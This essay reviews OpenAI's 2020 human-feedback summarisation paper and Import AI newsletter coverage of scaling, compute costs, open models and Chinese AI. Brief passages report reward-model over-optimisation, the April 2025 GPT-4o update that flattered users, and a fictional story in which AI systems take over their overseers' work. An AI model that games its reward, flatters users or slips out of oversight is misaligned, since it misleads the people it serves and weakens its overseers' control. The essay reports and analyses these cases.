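NeurIPS's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reproduces the reports of the paper's four conference reviewers. Two found almost nothing new in the method, and they were right, since both formulas are close to those of 2019, but they recommended the paper for its results and data. A third objected that close contact with labellers "cannot be a good contribution", but later admitted to underestimating the work and raised the score from 2 to 6. The objection seems mistaken after the failure of 2019, though the researchers also used larger models and started from a supervised one, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better labelling.

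The published paper includes a test of optimizing ROUGE directly, although one reviewer complained that the researchers criticized ROUGE without one. The researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score from either ROUGE or a reward model. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries picked using ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, than the quality of those picked using the reward model.

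The method's cost was harder to defend. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, or 32 graphics processors running for ten days, and one reviewer noted that many researchers couldn't afford this. OpenAI replied in its own account that a small model trained with human feedback could beat a much larger one trained without it, so the method was cheaper than building bigger models for a particular task.

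But the comparisons had also taken thousands of hours of labellers' time. The researchers did not put the same effort into paying people to write excellent summaries and fine-tuning a model on those, because they considered it too expensive. They showed convincingly that training on human feedback works better than imitating Reddit users, but did not test whether it works better than imitating careful, well-paid writers.

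Stiennon and colleagues asked whose preferences the model learns, which none of the four reviewers did. Of the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. More importantly, the researchers had defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained the labellers to match it. They thought this acceptable for summaries, but wrote that where people disagree about how a model should behave, the affected groups should help to define good behaviour and work as labellers. They offered no procedure for when those groups disagree.

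### A job notice and a story

Clark ran no item on the paper in September, but in October he covered other companies' ways of steering language models. Issue 217 has a short item on GeDi, a Salesforce tool that can steer GPT-3 away from biased text, and issue 218 has a longer one on an NVIDIA system that guides a model with an external knowledge base.

OpenAI's paper appears in issue 218 only in a job notice in van der Merwe's section. The notice says that OpenAI's Reflection team, which wrote the paper, is hiring people to align the GPT-3 API with users' preferences. It cites a "recent report on fine-tuning the model with human feedback" as an example, without giving a title or any results. "The model" is loose wording, since the experiments used smaller models of GPT-3's type, not the 175-billion-parameter version. Readers could still learn from the notice that OpenAI meant to use the method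 on its commercial product, and perhaps on its other technology.

Clark came closer to the subject in "The Shadow Company", the story in issue 216 in which a model of the overseers' preferences takes over their work. Near the end, some executives can't remember deciding to give the machines full autonomy but feel sure they wanted it.

The over-trained summaries in the experiment were so bad that any labeller could reject them, but the executives in Clark's story have come to approve of whatever the machines do, so asking them would reveal nothing. Stiennon and colleagues worried about the related problem of how to use human feedback on tasks that people can't easily judge. They suggested training AI systems to help people judge them.

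### From summaries to chatbots

OpenAI soon extended the method beyond summaries. In early 2022 it introduced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed later that year, with much the same training adapted to conversation. At its launch, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, and blamed this on trainers who preferred longer answers and on over-optimization. Both problems had already appeared in the work on Reddit summaries.

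By 2025 developers were using human feedback alongside other methods. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so a model can train on the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on such checks for R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for that part of the training because a model might exploit them. It still used reward models to make R1 more helpful and less harmful in general conversation, where no simple check exists.

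In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial had seemed to like it.

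## Who can afford to build large models: compute, power and China

Human feedback adjusts a model that somebody has already pre-trained, and in 2020 few organisations could pay for pre-training on the scale of GPT-3. Several items in Import AI that summer touched on what those organisations stood to gain. Put together, they make an argument:

1. Networks become more capable as they grow and train with more data and compute, according to van der Merwe's item on the scaling hypothesis in issue 215.
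2. Training the largest models costs millions of dollars, as Clark noted in issue 212.
3. People who build computing infrastructure gain political power, Clark wrote in the same item.
4. The few organisations that can make large generative models also gain influence over culture, as Clark suggested in issue 205.

If all this is right, political and cultural power will drift towards whoever can buy the most compute. But this argument is pieced together from separate items by two writers over ten weeks, and neither of them made it in full.

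### How ability grows with scale

Van der Merwe was summarising an essay by Gwern, who mentioned in *July 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020) having considerably expanded it as people discovered new uses for GPT-3. In van der Merwe's summary, simple networks with enough scale would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, and there is probably no "special ingredient" to discover. Gwern's evidence was that the jump in size to GPT-3 had not brought the diminishing returns many people had expected. Van der Merwe found the hypothesis plausible, but thought it might be settled only if somebody builds AGI.

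The remark about diminishing returns needs a qualification. Brown and colleagues fitted this curve to their GPT-3 models:

```
L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)
```

L is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies L by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.9, so the error falls by roughly a tenth. Reducing it by another tenth takes ten times as much compute again. The trend held, which impressed people, but each step cost far more than the last. The curve doesn't predict which abilities a given step will bring.

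The argument about power assumes only that larger models will stay more useful than smaller ones for a while, which is a weaker claim than the full scaling hypothesis. The evidence for this weaker claim was fairly good. In October, for example, Clark reported that NVIDIA had scaled a story-writing system from 124 million to 8.3 billion parameters and raised its consistency score from 74.5% to 93.0%.

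Issue 215, however, described a much smaller model that outscored GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks. The model, trained by researchers in Munich, had 223 million parameters and averaged 74.0, while GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 175 billion. Both systems used 32 labelled examples for each task, but GPT-3 only had them in its prompt, whereas the Munich team used them for fine-tuning. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), uses patterns written by people to turn each task into a sentence with a gap to fill, and also draws on unlabelled examples. The resulting models are specialised for the tasks in the test and can't write an essay or a computer program as GPT-3 can.

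The parameter counts are also a little misleading, because PET used ALBERT, a Google network that reuses the same parameters in each of its twelve layers. ALBERT therefore does about as much arithmetic per word as an ordinary network with 2.4 billion parameters, which is still roughly 70 times less than GPT-3 does.

Clark acknowledged that PET-based systems would have fewer capabilities overall, but he concluded that very large models show what is possible and so give other researchers a reason to find cheaper ways of doing it. On this view, whoever has the biggest computer reaches a new capability first, but others can reach it before long.

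### The price of a training run

A common rule of thumb gives the arithmetic needed to train a language model:

```
operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
```

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words and word fragments), which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The cloud company Lambda estimated in 2020 that one NVIDIA V100, a leading processor at the time, would take 355 years to do this, and that renting enough of them would cost at least $4.6 million. Salaries and failed attempts would add to that.

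Google could easily have trained GPT-3. *Google breaks AI performance records in MLPerf with world's fastest training supercomputer* (Kumar, 2020) announced the machine behind the training records in issue 208. It had 4,096 of Google's own chips and a peak speed of over 430 petaflops, or 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second (Synced, 2020). At 40% of that speed, it could have done the arithmetic for GPT-3 in about three weeks. NVIDIA's new A100 was the fastest single chip on all eight tests, so Google owed its lead largely to the number of chips it had. Clark attributed such results to years of multibillion-dollar spending by large technology companies, along with their research labs.

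In issue 214 Clark covered an estimate from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. Google's machine had a peak speed about 430 times higher, although that figure was for low-precision arithmetic. If the estimate was about right, the largest companies already had enough hardware to run such a system. They lacked the software, and training it might take much more compute than running it.

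Van der Merwe pointed out that GPT-3 was expensive for AI research but cost very little compared with military and government spending. In issue 212, he noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost around 0.4% of American GDP. In 2020 that share would have been about $84 billion, enough to train GPT-3 18,000 times at Lambda's price. So university departments and most start-ups couldn't afford to train such a model, but almost any rich country's government could.

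The same item reported that no state seemed to have started a project of this kind for AGI, and that private firms weren't investing billions in it either. Firms began making investments of that size within a few years. The researchers he summarised thought that a crash programme makes sense only when a problem divides into parts that thousands of people can work on at once. Physicists could not have built an atomic bomb in 1932 with any amount of money, because they still lacked basic insights. If the scaling hypothesis is right and progress comes mostly from more chips and data, money can speed it up, and AGI would be more like the bomb in 1942 than in 1932. This item and the one on the scaling hypothesis appeared three weeks apart, and Van der Merwe did not connect them.

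### Volunteers and public machines

Clark's remark about political power came in an item on Hivemind, software for training large models on volunteers' computers. In the usual method of distributed training, each machine holds a full copy of the model and constantly exchanges corrections to it with the others. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sending that much data once over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take about 39 hours.

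Hivemind's developers therefore used a mixture of experts, a network made up of many small networks with a "gate" that chooses a few of them for each input:

```
y = g₁(x)·f₁(x) + … + gₖ(x)·fₖ(x)
```

Here x is the input, f₁ to fₖ are the k experts that the gate has chosen, g₁ to gₖ are the weights it gives them, and y is the combined output. Each volunteer's computer holds a few experts. The machine running a training step finds the chosen experts over the internet, sends them x and adds up their weighted outputs, so nobody has to send the whole model. If a volunteer switches a computer off, training can go on with the experts that respond.

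That June, Google had trained a translation network with more than 600 billion parameters in four days, using a mixture of experts inside its own data centres. Van der Merwe's description of GPT-3 as "perhaps the largest neural network ever trained" was probably out of date, though only part of Google's network works on any one word. Training a mixture of experts over home internet connections is much harder. Hivemind's developers conceded that reaching the idea's full potential was "a monumental task well outside the restrictions of one publication".

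Clark called infrastructure, and who has access to it, "inherently political", and thought systems like Hivemind might spread power more widely. The evidence since then mostly suggests that home computers are not a practical way to train large models. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across several continents, but it used data-centre processors.

The early open copies of GPT-3 depended on a large company. Clark reported in March 2021 that Google was giving Eleuther, a group of volunteers, hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of compute a month. Eleuther used it to train models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. That October, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a model with 530 billion parameters, which they did not release. Eleuther did not have the compute to match them, but Clark (2021) noted with some surprise in *Import AI 270* that their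 training data included The Pile, a collection of text that Eleuther had built and given away.

Governments could also provide computing power. CSET reported in 2020 that US senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich had introduced a bill to create a task force that would plan a national cloud computing system, giving researchers and students compute and data. The task force delivered its plan in January 2023, and a pilot began a year later. Issues 205 and 208 to 216 don't mention any such proposal, which is a gap in a newsletter so concerned with who owns infrastructure, especially since many of its readers work in policy.

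Governments can restrain the owners of infrastructure too. Clark wrote in issue 214 that buying ARM would make NVIDIA one of the most influential companies in the future of computation. Regulators in several countries objected, and NVIDIA gave up the purchase in February 2022.

### Chips and ideas

*The Hardware Lottery*, a paper by Google Brain researcher Sara Hooker that Clark covered in issue 215, argued that the available chips help decide which ideas succeed. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks by the 1980s, but the processors of the time worked through instructions largely one after another, and training a large network needs huge numbers of multiplications at once. In 2012 a team in Toronto used graphics processors, which suit that kind of work, and won over much of the field with its results in image recognition. Hooker thought other ideas might now be held back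 in the same way. Her example was capsule networks, an alternative design that few people invest in because some of its steps run poorly on current chips.

This weakens the evidence for the scaling hypothesis somewhat. GPT-3's success shows that one family of networks improves with size on the chips that suit it. A different design might do better on different chips, but nobody can find out without building those chips, which is expensive, so Hooker's claim is also hard to test. If she is right, companies that buy chips in bulk influence which research other people can do, even when those companies publish all their own work.

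### Clark's clones

In his essay in issue 205, Clark compared generative models to people cloned cheaply to do work. He thought most readers would accept a thousand excellent chefs or jewellers, but that a thousand copies of Andy Warhol, or of the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays, would be different because they would shape mass culture. He then supposed that only a tiny number of organisations could make clones, that the process was imperfect, and that nobody could see how a clone's mind worked. The makers of generative models, he wrote, should be able to say what values a model has and how they decided it was the right one to copy. Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director, thought they had only crude answers.

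The analogy didn't fit GPT-3 very well. A clone of Warhol has one character, whereas GPT-3 would imitate a lawyer or a neo-Nazi depending on the prompt, so its users chose much of its character. The analogy fits chatbots better, because training on human feedback gives a model a fairly steady manner and set of opinions, and the developer decides what the labellers should reward. Once hundreds of millions of people consult the same few chatbots, it becomes pressing to ask, as Clark did, whose values those chatbots have.

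### China in the newsletter

The Chinese work in these issues is nearly all computer vision. Issue 205 covers a line of Hikvision cameras with built-in programs for reading number plates, recognising faces, counting hard hats on building sites and monitoring queues. Issue 211 covers Baidu's release of a fast program for detecting objects in video, which extends the well-known YOLO system. YOLO's original creator had stopped working on computer vision because of its military uses and threat to privacy. Issue 212 describes a dataset published by the retailer JD, with about 150,000 pictures of 10,000 products. JD's best model named the product correctly 64% of the time.

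Clark called the Baidu item "some small crumb of evidence" for his forecast that a growing share of powerful surveillance technology would come from researchers affiliated with authoritarian states over the next five years. That description is about right, because Baidu's program can count cars as well as follow pedestrians, and the other new version of YOLO he mentioned came from a single Russian developer.

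No Chinese language model appears in issues 205 or 208 to 216. No Chinese organisation had announced anything close to GPT-3 by then, although Baidu had smaller models for understanding text. The first counterpart came by December 2020, when the title of issue 226 included "a Chinese GPT2". This was presumably CPM, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

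Huawei presented PanGu in April 2021, less than a year after the GPT-3 paper. Clark, in *Import AI 269*, put it at around 200 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and contrasted it with a 10-billion-parameter conversational model from Baidu. A week later he covered another Chinese GPT-3-style model, from the server maker Inspur. Huawei trained PanGu on much less text than GPT-3 was trained on, so it had caught up less than the model's size suggests. But it used its own Ascend chips, which mattered a good deal once the US restricted sales of NVIDIA's best processors to China.

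### Was the open-release forecast right?

Van der Merwe's forecast came from Metaculus. It gave a 50% chance that somebody would open-source a language model with more than 100 billion parameters by mid-2022. Three large language models were released within ten weeks of one another around that deadline.

| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Meta | 3 May 2022 | 175 billion | On request, for non-commercial research |
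| YaLM 100B | Yandex, a Russian internet company | 23 June 2022 | 100 billion | Free download under a standard open-source licence |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research project | 12 July 2022 | 176 billion | Free download, with a list of forbidden uses |

Strictly, the answer is no, though only narrowly. It would be yes if OPT-175B counted, but Meta chose who could have that model. YaLM had the right licence and met the deadline by a week, but it had 100 billion parameters and the threshold was more than 100 billion. BLOOM was large enough and anyone could download it, but it came out twelve days late, and its licence forbids particular uses, which a strictly open-source licence can't do.

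The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whichever outcome occurs. As a guess at the date, however, this forecast was very good.

BigScience used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, an open model of GPT-3's size, within about two years of GPT-3's release. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM needs about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Van der Merwe had warned in issue 214 that powerful models would soon be available without the safeguards of an API, and BLOOM was available that way to anyone with a large enough server.

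People still disagree about what "open" means. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable releases and finds that none includes the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition. But Mozilla's technology chief praises a Swiss consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

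### How far open models trail in 2026

In 2026 the leading models are still closed, meaning their owners don't release the parameters. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on 1 September in an index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The next four were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed ones reached earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so with a 4.4-month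 lead they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, only matched what closed models could do at least six months earlier.

These comparisons support Clark's view of the small Munich model more than the argument that compute brings lasting control. A lead of a few months is valuable to a company selling to programmers, or to a government worried about hackers, but rivals keep catching up. Because Kimi's weights are available, anyone with enough hardware can also fine-tune it to behave differently, which reduces the influence a few developers have over culture. Pre-training Kimi's successor will still take a very large cluster of chips.
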